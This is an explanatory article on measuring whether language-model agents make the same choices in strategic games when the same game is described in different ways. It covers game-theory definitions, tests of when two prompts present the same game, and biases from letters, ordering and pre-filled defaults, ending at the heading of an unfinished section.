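# Framing invariance as a robustness measure for AI agents in strategic games

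## What framing invariance is, and the game theory it needs

Framing invariance means choosing the same way in a strategic situation however it is described. An AI agent here is a language model that acts on a person's behalf. To test one for framing invariance, researchers present the same game in several ways, such as a business meeting, a chat between friends and a bare table of payoffs, and measure how much its choices change. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and the payoff to each for every combination of actions. A frame is one way of presenting a game in words, numbers or layout. Two frames are payoff-equivalent if they present the same actions and payoffs, apart from a known renaming. An invariance score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model's choices have the same distribution under every frame tested.

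Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, gave GPT-4 several such frames. One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one frame the model played a chief executive about to meet a counterpart from another firm, and in another it played one of two friends settling on a code of conduct. They ran each frame 300 times with the same points at stake. GPT-4 never cooperated in the business trials but cooperated in about 99% of the trials between friends. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, read the second figure from the published charts as 296 of 300. Their formula gives these two results an invariance score of about 0.05.

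That number shows that the choices changed, but not whether they changed for a bad reason. The earlier version of the study, Lorè and Heydari's *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), includes the full prompts, and the two stories differ in goal as well as setting. The goal is the largest profit for the firm in the business prompt, and whatever most benefits the friendship and fits the player's personal values in the friends prompt. Both prompts end with the same instruction to aim for the highest possible score in points.

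Such a score is useful to anyone deploying a purchasing or negotiating agent. Shao's *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (2026) reports that companies can now give AI agents a budget and rules for choosing software on Amazon's AWS Marketplace, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts. These agents read text written by the other side, so a supplier might win a concession by opening with talk of old friendship, without offering anything in return. Lorè and Heydari also warn that a model may not recognise that an adversary can choose a frame strategically. A firm that has tested its agent on only one neutral prompt has learned little about how the agent behaves under a warmer or more hostile one.

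GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may not change their behaviour as much when the framing changes. The evidence on later models is mixed. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a safety benchmark built on game theory, adding explicit payoffs to a realistic story raised self-interested equilibrium play by 7.7 percentage points, averaged over 14 models and two games. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that five commercial models changed how often they cooperated when only the units of the payoffs changed. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) suggests more stable behaviour. It retold a public goods game, in which members of a group decide how much to pay into a common pool, as a community project. Llama-3.3-70B kept cooperating, while o1-mini contributed moderately more than before but still leaned strongly towards defection. The retold version was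 run once and the original five times, so the experiment could easily have missed a small shift.

### Best responses, dominant actions and equilibria

Game theory gives a reason to expect invariance. *Nash Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter by Osborne (2002), defines a strategic game by its players, the actions available to each, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of actions, which payoffs represent as numbers. Each player chooses once, without knowing what the others have chosen. The definition doesn't include the story used to describe the game. Osborne writes that two friends deciding whether to work hard on a joint project or goof off may face a game that differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma "only in the names of the actions". Two firms setting prices may also face this game. Each earns $1,000 if both price high and $600 if both price low, while a firm that undercuts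 a high-priced rival earns $1,200 and the rival loses $200. Game theory predicts the same choice in each case. Osborne cautions experimenters, however, that a description can convey more than the payoffs, because a person who hears "joint project" may fall back on habits from real ones.

In a two-player game, a player's best response is the action with the highest payoff given what the other player, the co-player, does. An action is dominant if it has a higher payoff than any other action, whatever the co-player does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the other's. Neither player can gain by changing only their own action, though the outcome may not be good for either.

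Lorè and Heydari used four games, all built from the numbers 10, 5, 3 and 2. In each cell below, the player's own payoff comes first and the co-player's second.

| Game | Both cooperate | Player cooperates, co-player defects | Player defects, co-player cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5, 5 | 2, 10 | 10, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Snowdrift (Chicken) | 5, 5 | 3, 10 | 10, 3 | 2, 2 |
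| Stag Hunt | 10, 10 | 2, 5 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Prisoner's Delight (Harmony) | 10, 10 | 3, 5 | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 10 points instead of 5, and defecting against a defector earns 3 instead of 2. Defection is therefore dominant, and a payoff-maximising player always defects. The dilemma is that two such players earn 3 points each, when they would have earned 5 each by cooperating.

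Prisoner's Delight reverses this. Cooperation earns 10 against a cooperator and 3 against a defector, while defection earns 5 and 2, so cooperation is dominant and there is no conflict between private and joint interest. The game is a useful check on an agent because a model that defects has probably misread the payoffs, though Lorè and Heydari also allow for something like spite.

Neither of the other two games has a dominant action. Snowdrift is named after a story of two drivers stuck behind a bank of snow. Each would rather the other shovelled, but would sooner shovel alone than stay stuck. The best response is to do the opposite of the co-player, defecting against a cooperator (for a payoff of 10 rather than 5) and cooperating with a defector (3 rather than 2). The Stag Hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while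 each is tempted by a passing hare. Here the best response is to match the co-player, cooperating with a cooperator (10 rather than 5) and defecting against a defector (3 rather than 2). Each game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In Snowdrift one player cooperates and the other defects, and in the Stag Hunt both choose the same action.

What a payoff-maximising player does in these two games depends on what it expects. Let q be the probability that the co-player cooperates. The average payoffs are then:

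- Snowdrift: cooperating earns 5q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 2q, and defecting earns 10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q.
- Stag Hunt: cooperating earns 10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q, and defecting earns 5q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 2q.

In both games the two lines cross at q = 1/6. Above that point the player should defect in Snowdrift and cooperate in the Stag Hunt, and below it the player should do the opposite. A player who has no idea what to expect, and so sets q at one half, earns an average of 6 by defecting in Snowdrift and 4 by cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, that player averages 6 by cooperating and 4 by defecting.

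The crossing point also gives a third equilibrium. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) defines a mixed strategy as a probability distribution over a player's actions. If both players cooperate with probability 1/6, each is indifferent between the two actions, so neither can gain by changing. This equilibrium depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order, whereas the advice for the Prisoner's Dilemma depends only on the order. Raising the 10 in Snowdrift to 12 lowers the probability to 1/8, although both players still rank the outcomes as before.

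The analysis so far assumes that a player cares only about its own points. If the player instead gives the co-player's points equal weight, the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table is worth 10 to it if both cooperate, 12 if exactly one does, and 6 if neither does. Cooperating is then the better reply to a defector, so defection is no longer dominant. A frame that changes what the agent values can therefore change the game even if the printed payoffs stay the same.

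### Why a language model has a distribution of choices

Ask a language model for its move twice and it may give two answers. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each possible next token it computes a score, and a formula called softmax, which *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) sets out, converts the scores into probabilities: divide each score by a setting called the temperature, take the exponential, and rescale so that everything sums to 1. The software then draws the next token at random with those probabilities. If the answer must be the single letter C or D, and g is the gap between the score for C and the score for D, the probability of cooperating works out as

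P(C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / temperature)).

The lower the temperature, the more often the model picks the higher-scoring token. With a gap of 1 in favour of C, the model cooperates about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 78% at 0.8 and 99% at 0.2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the top-scoring token.

The action distribution is the share of repeated trials in which a model picks each action under one frame. With two actions, it is usually summarised by the cooperation rate, which is the share of trials in which the model picks the action that benefits both players if both choose it. GPT-4's 296 cooperative answers in 300 trials give a rate of 0.987. An action distribution has the same form as a mixed strategy, but its randomness has a different source. A player in a mixed equilibrium randomises in the proportions that leave the co-player indifferent between actions, whereas a model's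 proportions come from its token scores and the temperature. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no payoff-maximising player would randomise, so a cooperation rate of 0.3 cannot be equilibrium play.

Temperature can greatly change an invariance score. For example, a model might favour cooperation by a logit gap of 1 under a friendly frame and defection by the same gap under a business frame. At temperature 1, its cooperation rates are 73% and 27%, and the formula of Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues gives a score of about 0.84. At temperature 0, it always cooperates under the friendly frame and never under the business frame, so the score is 0. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues therefore hold the sampling settings fixed when they compare frames. Lorè and Heydari used a temperature of 0.8 throughout, partly because it was close to the default in consumer chat products and partly because a lower setting would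 hide the models' probabilistic behaviour.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee one fixed answer either. It removes the deliberate randomness, but *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some variation between runs remains, most of all in reasoning models, where an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning. Some of those models do not accept the setting at all. Part of the remaining variation comes from the computing hardware. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this part in token probabilities and found that it hardly matters when a probability is near 0 or 1, but matters considerably between 0.2 and 0.8. A model's choice is therefore least repeatable when it gives cooperating and defecting similar probabilities.

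Choosing well, repeatability and framing invariance are easy to confuse. An agent chooses well if its actions serve its user's aims, given the payoffs and what the co-player is likely to do. It is repeatable if it picks the same action each time it gets the same prompt. It is framing-invariant if its action distribution stays the same when the frame changes but the game does not.

An agent can have any one of these without the others. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) measured whether models repeated their answers to multiple-choice questions separately from whether those answers were right. GPT-4 was highly repeatable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Any two of its trials would agree about 97% of the time in the friends frame and always in the business frame. But it was almost as far from invariant across the two frames as the scale allows. A model that tossed a fair coin under every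 frame would be perfectly invariant but not repeatable at all. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out that a model can be invariant by ignoring the game. One that always defected would score 1 for invariance in all four games, but in Prisoner's Delight, against a co-player who cooperates, it would get 5 points each time when it could have had 10.

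## Deciding which presentations count as the same game

A change in an agent's choices counts against its invariance only if the game stayed the same. Game theorists have several definitions of when two games are the same, and two prompts can present the same game under a loose definition but different games under a strict one. A tester has to choose a definition before writing any frames, because it determines which frames can be compared.

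### Renaming and reordering

The strictest definition is payoff equivalence, which Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues state formally. Each player has a list that matches every old action name to exactly one new name. Call the player's list ℓ₁ and the co-player's ℓ₂. If u is either player's payoff in the original game and u′ is that player's payoff in the new frame, then for every pair of actions a₁ and a₂

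u′(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = u(a₁, a₂).

For example, a frame might rename cooperation "hold the price" and defection "undercut" in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the table above. Two firms that both hold must then earn 5 each, a firm that holds while its rival undercuts must earn 2 while the rival earns 10, and the remaining payoffs must also match the table. A frame that pays 500 euros instead of 5 points fails this definition, even if it also multiplies every other payoff by 100.

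The two lists need not match, which can mislead a tester. Suppose a Stag Hunt uses the letters A and B, and A means cooperate for the player but defect for the co-player. Mutual cooperation is now (A, B), worth 10 each, while at (A, A) the player hunts alone for 2 points and the co-player gets 5. The player now does best by choosing the opposite letter to the co-player's, instead of matching it as in the ordinary Stag Hunt. The game is the same, but a model that simply tends to match letters will seem to have changed its play.

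Reordering is just as harmless in principle, since a frame can list defection before cooperation, or describe the four outcomes in any sequence, without changing a payoff. Swapping the players goes beyond the definition of Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, which renames actions but keeps each player in place. The two seats are interchangeable in all four games in the table because those games are symmetric, but they aren't in an asymmetric game. If the player has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the co-player has those of Prisoner's Delight, defection is dominant for the player and cooperation for the co-player. Moving the model to the other seat then changes its problem, even though the game as a whole is the same.

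The order of the numbers inside a cell matters most. If a frame lists the co-player's payoff first and the model reads it as its own, the model swaps the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs for cooperating against a defector (2) and defecting against a cooperator (10). Cooperation then looks dominant, because it appears to earn more than defection against both a cooperator (5 versus 2) and a defector (10 versus 3). *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) guards against this by stating in its matrix-game prompts that the player's own payoff comes first.

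### Rescaling the payoffs

A looser definition also allows a positive affine change of the payoffs, which replaces each payoff u with

u′ = au + b, where a is greater than 0.

Such a change cannot alter a best response. Whatever the co-player is likely to do, b adds the same amount to the average payoff of both actions, and multiplying by a scales the difference between those averages but keeps its sign. For example, multiplying the Snowdrift payoffs by 100 and subtracting 200 turns 10, 5, 3 and 2 into 800, 300, 100 and 0. If the co-player cooperates with probability q, cooperating then earns 100 + 200q on average and defecting earns 800q. The two are equal at q = 1/6, as with the original payoffs.

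Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, uses a more generous version, in which each player has its own a, and b can depend on what the co-player does. This is still safe for best responses, because a player cannot influence the co-player's action and so cannot chase the bonus. But it can do odd things to a social dilemma. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma and give each player 7 extra points whenever the other one defects:

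| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 5, 5 | 9, 10 |
| Player defects | 10, 9 | 10, 10 |

Defection is still dominant, by the same margins of 5 points and 1 point, but the dilemma is gone because mutual defection now gives each player 10 and mutual cooperation only 5. A tester who still reported a "cooperation rate" would be measuring how often agents choose an action that is bad for both players. For invariance tests on social dilemmas, it's safer to use the same a and b for the whole table.

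Tewolde proves that, among changes that apply a formula to each player's payoff in each outcome, only affine ones preserve best responses in every game. Other changes may still preserve them in a particular game. For example, squaring every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves defection dominant. In Snowdrift, squaring keeps the ranking of outcomes but changes best responses. A player should defect when the other player's chance of cooperating is above 1/6 under the original payoffs, but above 1/16 under the squared ones, so a player who puts that chance at 10% should switch from cooperating to defecting.

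All of this assumes that the payoffs are utilities, meaning numbers whose average the player tries to maximise. Tewolde cites a result by Hammond that two sets of utilities express the same preferences only if a positive affine change turns one into the other. Making such a change to amounts of money may not preserve the player's preferences. For example, if the Snowdrift payoffs are in dollars and the player's utility is the square root of the dollars it gets, each extra dollar matters a little less, and the player's crossing point is about 0.26. Adding $100 to every outcome lowers it to about 0.17, but would not change the crossing point of a player who maximised average dollars.

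Concern for the other player causes a similar problem. A player who gives both sides' points equal weight will cooperate against a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperating yields a total of 2 + 10 and defecting yields 3 + 3. Dividing only the co-player's points by ten changes the totals to 2 + 1 and 3 + 0.3, so the same player defects. Tewolde's definition permits this rescaling. Whether a rescaled frame is equivalent therefore depends on the agent's goal, which a tester has to state before claiming equivalence. Language models sometimes respond to a change of units alone, which is a reason to test rescaling separately from renaming.

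### Game trees and tables

Tables suit games in which everyone moves once and at the same time. Game theorists draw a tree for games with an order of moves. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, describe the tree's parts as points where a player must decide, branches for the possible moves, and payoffs at the ends. If a player cannot tell some of its decision points apart, those points form a single information set.

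Any tree can be turned into a table by letting each player choose a complete plan at the start. Suppose a buyer first decides whether to negotiate and then, having learned nothing new, whether to open high or low. The buyer has four plans, but "walk away, and open high if negotiating" always has the same result as "walk away, and open low if negotiating". Merging plans that give the same results whatever the other players do leaves three. The resulting table is called the reduced normal form. *Compactification of Extensive Game Structures and Backward Dominance Procedure* (2019) defines two trees as equivalent if their reduced normal forms match after renaming.

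Thompson found four small edits that turn any tree into any equivalent one, in a RAND memorandum called *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*:

- Interchange of moves swaps the order of two players' moves when neither player learns the other's choice first.
- Coalescing of moves merges successive choices by one player into a single choice, as with the buyer who opens high, opens low or walks away.
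- Addition of a superfluous move inserts a choice that makes no difference to the result.
- Inflation and deflation split or merge information sets whose points differ only in the player's own earlier moves.

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, went further and argued that a good solution to a game should not change under such edits. They asked which equilibria are self-enforcing, and listed invariance among the conditions that seem necessary for this. They also allowed any plan that only randomises between other plans to be removed from the table. Their view is attractive because a player who can work out in advance what to do in every contingency should lose nothing by settling on a whole plan at the start.

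The usual objection is that a table doesn't show whether a threat is believable. Hillas and Kohlberg give a small example that can be read as a story about entering a market. A newcomer decides whether to enter. If it does, the established firm either shares the market or starts a price war. In each pair of payoffs, the newcomer's comes first.

| | Share if the newcomer enters | Price war if the newcomer enters |
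|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Enter | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium of the table, the newcomer enters and the established firm shares. In another, the newcomer stays out because it fears a price war, and the established firm loses nothing by planning one because it never has to carry out the plan. In the tree, the plan does not seem credible, because once the newcomer has entered, the established firm gets 1 by sharing and 0 by fighting.

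The table also shows that the threat is weak, because planning a war never pays more than planning to share and pays less if the newcomer enters, so a cautious firm would avoid it. This argument doesn't cover every game. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss a game from Kohlberg and Mertens that includes a chance event with probability α partway through. The reduced table is the same for every α, but sequential equilibrium, which requires sensible play at every point in the tree, gives a different solution for each. The second player chooses "left" with probability (4 − 3α)/(8 − 4α), which falls from about 1/2 to about 1/4 as α rises from near 0 to near 1. Hillas and Kohlberg would keep invariance and accept a set of equilibria as the solution instead of a single one.

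Others are less willing to require invariance. *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (2019) treats it as an interesting property that a solution may have, not as part of rationality. Nash equilibrium is invariant under every edit that preserves the reduced normal form, but subgame perfection, which rules out empty threats like the price war, is invariant only under the interchange of moves. In *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, Elmes and Reny (1994) object only to Thompson's inflation and deflation edit, which they argue alters a game's strategic features. They show that the other edits, one of them modified, are enough for games in which players remember their own past.

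Frames that differ only by an interchange of moves can safely be treated as the same game. "You both choose at the same time" and "your counterpart has already chosen, but you will learn the choice only at the meeting" describe the same problem. A frame in which the established firm states a plan and one in which it acts after the newcomer has entered are equivalent only on Kohlberg and Mertens's view. An agent that sometimes plans a price war but never starts one would lose points on a score that pooled the two, even though many game theorists would see nothing wrong with its behaviour.

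### Separating the payoffs from the rest of the prompt

The definitions so far compare games that someone has already written down formally. A prompt is a page of text, and the tester has to decide which parts of it belong to the game. Dong and colleagues write a decision environment e as a pair (x, z). The payoff-relevant features x are those that affect the evaluator's utility, the evaluator being whoever judges the agent's choice, and z is everything else in the presentation. Formally, the value of an action a depends on the environment only through x:

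u(a, e) = ũ(a, x).

Their example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and the other player either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The sum, the permitted offers, the two roles and the results of accepting or rejecting belong to x. Whether the proposer is called "Participant 365", "Employee 47" or "Player A" belongs to z.

Dong and colleagues prove that an agent that always chooses what is best for the evaluator will behave the same way wherever x is the same, provided that only one action distribution is best. Without that condition, the result fails. For example, suppose the evaluator counts only the agent's own points in Snowdrift, and the co-player cooperates with probability exactly 1/6. Both actions then earn the agent the same on average, so it could cooperate under every friendly frame and defect under every business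 frame without lowering its average payoff.

The split between x and z also depends on who the evaluator is, so the prompt alone doesn't determine it. If a purchasing agent learns that a seller has supplied the firm for twenty years, that fact is part of z for a manager who only wants the lowest price on this order, but part of x for one who also wants to keep the supplier. In a strategic game, x must also include any evidence about what the co-player will do, because the better action in the Stag Hunt depends on whether q is above 1/6. A word like "friend" may carry some of that evidence, but whether it gives the agent a good reason to act differently is a separate question.

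Some of Dong and colleagues' frames show how easily a rewrite can introduce x. In the basic version of their trust game, the player may send money to an anonymous participant, the money is multiplied on the way, and the recipient may return some of it. In two of the rewritten versions, the money is for a joint marketing campaign or a new branch, and the recipient is a business partner, whom the player would usually deal with again. In their rewritten ultimatum games, the responder is a collaborator on the research or book that earned the money, who might seem to deserve a share. These changes matter to an evaluator who cares about future dealings or fairness, but not to one who counts only the dollars from one exchange. All the rewritten ultimatum games keep the collaborator, so two of them can be compared with each other more safely than either can with the anonymous original.

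### Changes that look like framing

Removing the payoff numbers can leave the game undefined. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift tables differ only in where the 2 and the 3 go. A story in which both sides gain from cooperating and each is tempted to exploit the other fits either game, but defection is dominant only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* found more self-interested play after adding explicit payoffs to a story, and part of the effect may have come from telling the model which game it was in.

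A hint that the players will meet again also changes the game. Suppose that after each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma there is a probability d of another round, and that the co-player cooperates until the player first defects, then defects for good. Always cooperating earns 5/(1 − d) in total. Always defecting earns 10 in the first round and 3 in every later round, or 10 + 3d/(1 − d) in total. Always cooperating earns at least as much when d is 5/7 (about 0.71) or higher. For two shopkeepers on the same street, d could easily be above that threshold, even if the prompt gives payoffs for a single month.

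Stating that the meeting happens once may not be enough. Lorè and Heydari stated this in all five of their frames, but when they asked GPT-4 to explain one of its choices in the friends frame, its explanation included both the one-time nature of the event and the value of the friendship "beyond this interaction".

What the players know matters just as much. If a prompt reveals that the co-player has already cooperated, q becomes 1, and a payoff-maximising player should defect in Snowdrift and cooperate in the Stag Hunt. If the co-player instead sees the player's move before choosing, a player who defects in Snowdrift can expect to collect 10 points, because the co-player then gets 3 points for cooperating and only 2 for defecting. Neither change affects what a payoff-maximising player should do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so careless prompts are less of a problem in that game.

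Changing the stated goal is the easiest mistake to miss, because the payoff table stays exactly the same. Lorè and Heydari's five frames share their tables, their single meeting and their ban on communication. They differ in what the points stand for and in the motives they give the co-player:

| Frame | What the points measure | Co-player and its motive |
|---|---|---|
| Business meeting | The firm's profit | Chief executive on neutral terms, maximising its own firm's profit or benefit |
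| International summit | Economic gains or geopolitical advantages | Delegate on neutral terms, maximising its own nation's benefit |
| Environmental negotiation | The company's interests and public image | Fellow industry leader, maximising its own company's benefit |
| Team talk | The player's promotion opportunities | Acquaintance at work, maximising its own benefit |
| Chat between friends | Benefit to the friendship and fit with personal values | Friend, preserving the friendship and following its own beliefs |

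The business meeting and summit frames come closest to presenting the same game. The environmental negotiation adds a concern for public image and describes effects on smaller firms outside the game. The friends frame differs most, because it changes the co-player's motive as well as the player's goal. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues compared the business and friends frames, so the low scores they report for GPT-4 partly reflect a change in instructions.

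The Snowdrift game helps to separate a change in an agent's goal from a change in its beliefs about the co-player. As read from the published charts, GPT-4 cooperated in none of its 300 Snowdrift trials in the business frame and in 297 of 300 in the friends frame. In Snowdrift, defecting is the better reply to a cooperator. If GPT-4 was maximising its own points and merely expected a friend to be more cooperative, it would have had even more reason to defect. More trust in the co-player therefore doesn't explain the increase in cooperation, but a new goal could.

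### A checklist for each pair of frames

A tester can make these checks before collecting any choices. If a frame fails one, the tester should leave it out of the invariance score, but can rewrite it or use it to test how the agent responds to a different game.

1. **Recover the table from each prompt.** Someone who has not seen the original game should write down the players, the actions and both payoffs in every cell, using only the prompt. If they have to guess a number, the prompt has not fixed the game. Software can do some of this work. Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, had language models first identify what each player cannot observe and then write the game as code. Their full method recovered every game in a collection made up mostly of simultaneous two-player games, many of them described in several ways.
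2. **Compare the tables cell by cell.** Undo the renaming with the lists for both players, and check that the model has the same seat and that its own payoff is in the same position. If the numbers differ, look for a single a and b that account for all of them, and label the frame as rescaled.
3. **Confirm the goal.** Write one sentence for each prompt on what the agent should maximise and for whom. Check the role description and the final instruction separately, since they can conflict, as they do in Lorè and Heydari's friends prompt. A formal game file won't reveal this kind of conflict, so a person has to read the prompt.
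4. **Confirm the information.** List who moves when, what each player sees before moving, and what the prompt reveals about the co-player's character, motives or past choices.
5. **Confirm the horizon.** Check that each prompt gives the same number of rounds, then look for relationships that imply more of them, such as partners, neighbours, colleagues and regular suppliers.

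## Writing the frames and collecting the choices

A pair of prompts can pass all of these checks and still differ in the letters that name the actions, the order of the outcomes or the layout. Language models react to such details, although an agent has no reason to use them. A tester therefore has to plan for this nuisance variation as well as for social variation, which covers who the co-player is and what kind of occasion the game belongs to. The two kinds need separate scores, since an agent that changes its choice because of a letter has almost certainly made a mistake, but one that changes its choice because the co-player is a friend may not have.

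### Choosing the frame families

Most frames belong to one of six families, and each can distort the score in its own way.

| Family | What the prompt contains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare table or list | Only the rules, actions and payoffs | The model recognises a textbook game and repeats the textbook answer |
| Neutral story | A setting and a stranger | The setting brings in costs or laws that are not in the payoffs |
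| Cooperative story | A friend, ally or joint project | The story hints at future meetings or changes the goal |
| Competitive story | A rival or enemy | The model tries to beat the co-player instead of scoring well |
| Role | A job or identity for the model | The job comes with duties of its own |
| Arbitrary labels | Letters or invented words for the actions | The model favours certain letters |

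A competitive story can turn a correct answer into a wrong one unless the prompt states the goal. In Prisoner's Delight, for example, cooperation is dominant for a player who wants points, but a player who wants to finish ahead should defect, because defecting gives a 2-point lead over a cooperator and avoids falling 2 points behind a defector.

The mix of families also affects the overall score. Suppose a model cooperates 10% of the time in bare tables and 90% of the time in a story about friends. With one prompt of each kind, the difference in cooperation rates is 0.8. With ten bare tables and one story, the average difference over all pairs of prompts is only about 0.15, because most pairs compare one table with another. A tester should fix the list of families before seeing any choices, write the same number of prompts for each, and report the differences between families alongside that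 score.

### One game in three prompts

The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first table (with payoffs of 10, 5, 3 and 2) might look like this as a bare list:

> You and another player can each choose A or B. If you both choose A, you each get 5 points. If you choose A and the other player chooses B, you get 2 points and they get 10. If you choose B and the other player chooses A, you get 10 points and they get 2. If you both choose B, you each get 3 points.

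As a story about strangers:

> You and a stallholder you have never met are selling at a one-day fair. Each of you can send some customers to the other's stall (A) or keep all your customers (B). If you both send customers, you each get 5 points. If you send customers and the other stallholder keeps theirs, you get 2 points and they get 10. If you keep yours and the other stallholder sends customers, you get 10 points and they get 2. If you both keep your customers, you each get 3 points.

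As a story about friends:

> You and a close friend are selling at a one-day fair. Each of you can send some customers to the other's stall (A) or keep all your customers (B). If you both send customers, you each get 5 points. If you send customers and your friend keeps theirs, you get 2 points and they get 10. If you keep yours and your friend sends customers, you get 10 points and they get 2. If you both keep your customers, you each get 3 points.

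All three prompts then end in the same way:

> You each choose once, at the same time, and neither of you will learn what the other chose. Your only goal is to get as many points as you can for yourself. You may reason first, but your last line must contain only A or B.

Comparing the first two prompts shows the effect of adding a story. The second and third differ only in who the co-player is, so comparing them isolates the effect of the relationship. In a Stag Hunt, the better action depends on what the co-player is likely to do, so the tester would also need to state the same probability of cooperation in every version.

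The story is about customers rather than prices because a story about prices could introduce a consideration that is not in the payoff table. If "cooperate" meant keeping prices high, a model might defect because it took the arrangement for illegal price-fixing.

### Letters, order and layout

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play repeated games with two actions, A and B, and random payoffs. They used a model's internal activity to estimate its prediction of the opponent's action, worked out the best response to that prediction, and recorded the probability the model gave that response. The probability was often above 0.9 when the best response was A, but it was much lower and varied widely when the best response was B.

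In those prompts A was also listed first, so either the letter or the position could have caused the bias. When Sobotka and colleagues listed B first, the extra probability stayed with the letter A. They also tried the letters Z and Y. The models' beliefs about the opponent hardly changed, but the paper doesn't report their choices. The bias varies by model, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. Llama 3.1 70B favoured A, GPT-5.4 mini favoured B, and two models that reasoned before answering, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly lost the bias.

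The order of the actions had a large effect on a much smaller model, gemma-2-2b-it. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents built on this model to play against each other, and recorded their play before training as well. The prompts were bare lists of actions and payoffs. When the order of the actions was reversed, both players, before training, chose "cooperate" in the Prisoner's Dilemma, "swerve" in Chicken and "heads" in a coin-matching game in 99% of rounds on average. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was already high with the original order, so the change there was smaller than the 99% suggests. Putting the payoffs in a table also changed how the agents played before training, most of all in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

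Garcia Segura and colleagues then computed the model's choice probabilities for all 325 pairs of capital letters. In the opening round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the probability of cooperating was 0.12 when the letter I meant cooperate and X meant defect, 0.60 with H and K, and 0.68 with N and Y. They picked these pairs to get opponents with different starting behaviour, so two pairs chosen at random would usually differ less. But a tester who used I and X in a business story and N and Y in a story about friends could find a gap of 0.56 caused by the letters alone.

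The usual remedy is to run each story in four versions, in which "cooperate" is A or B and comes first or second. Averaging over the four stops a letter or a position from favouring one story over another. But it also hides part of the framing effect. Suppose a model picks A regardless of the story in a share b of trials, and in the rest cooperates at a rate p that depends on the story. Its average cooperation rate over the balanced versions is then

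b/2 + (1 − b)p.

If b is 0.5, cooperation rates of 0.9 among friends and 0.1 in business become 0.7 and 0.3. The gap falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the model seems more invariant because it often ignores the game. A model that always answered A would cooperate half the time in every story and get a perfect invariance score.

The tester can expose this bias by computing two separate scores. For the nuisance score, the tester compares the versions of a single story with each other. In the example, the cooperation rate is 0.5 higher when A means cooperate than when B does, which shows the size of the bias. For the social score, the tester averages the versions of each story and then compares the stories. The tester can conclude little from a high social score if the nuisance score is low.

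### Pre-filled answers

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested how the sentence introducing a default, meaning a quantity already filled in, affects seven models. They used two four-player, single-round games. In one, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool, which loses value if the group takes too much. In the other, each player contributes between 0 and 30 to a common fund, and everyone loses most of their remaining money if the total is below 60.

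Each prompt with a default gave the pre-filled number, followed by one of four sentences. Montero-Porras and colleagues measured the default's effect as the probability that a model chose that number with the default minus the probability that it did so without one. In the extraction game, the average effect was 0.70 when the sentence said the model could keep the pre-filled value or choose another, and 0.42 when it said to "select whatever number you prefer". In the contribution game, the averages were 0.43 and 0.15.

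Some models changed far more than the average between wordings that all left them free to choose. With a default of 26 in the extraction game, GPT-5.4 gave that number a probability of 0.27 when the prompt described it as pre-selected but open to change, and 0.88 under the "keep it or choose another" wording. With a default of 18, Llama 3.3 70B gave the default a probability of 0.99 under the pre-selected wording and 0.00 under the "whatever number you prefer" wording.

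In the results from Montero-Porras and colleagues, the average pull varies more across models than across wordings. In the extraction game, it ranges from 0.32 to 0.77 across models and from 0.37 to 0.73 across wordings. In the contribution game, it ranges from 0.00 to 0.63 across models and from 0.14 to 0.40 across wordings. These averages don't support their conclusion that the wording matters more than the choice of model, but the evidence does show that testing a model with a single wording can give badly misleading results.

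The simplest approach for an invariance test is to leave defaults out or use the same default sentence in every frame. Example answers need similar care, because showing the format with "Choice: A" may also act as a default. If the agent will handle pre-filled forms in deployment, the tester can vary their wording in a separate nuisance test.

### Generating frames automatically

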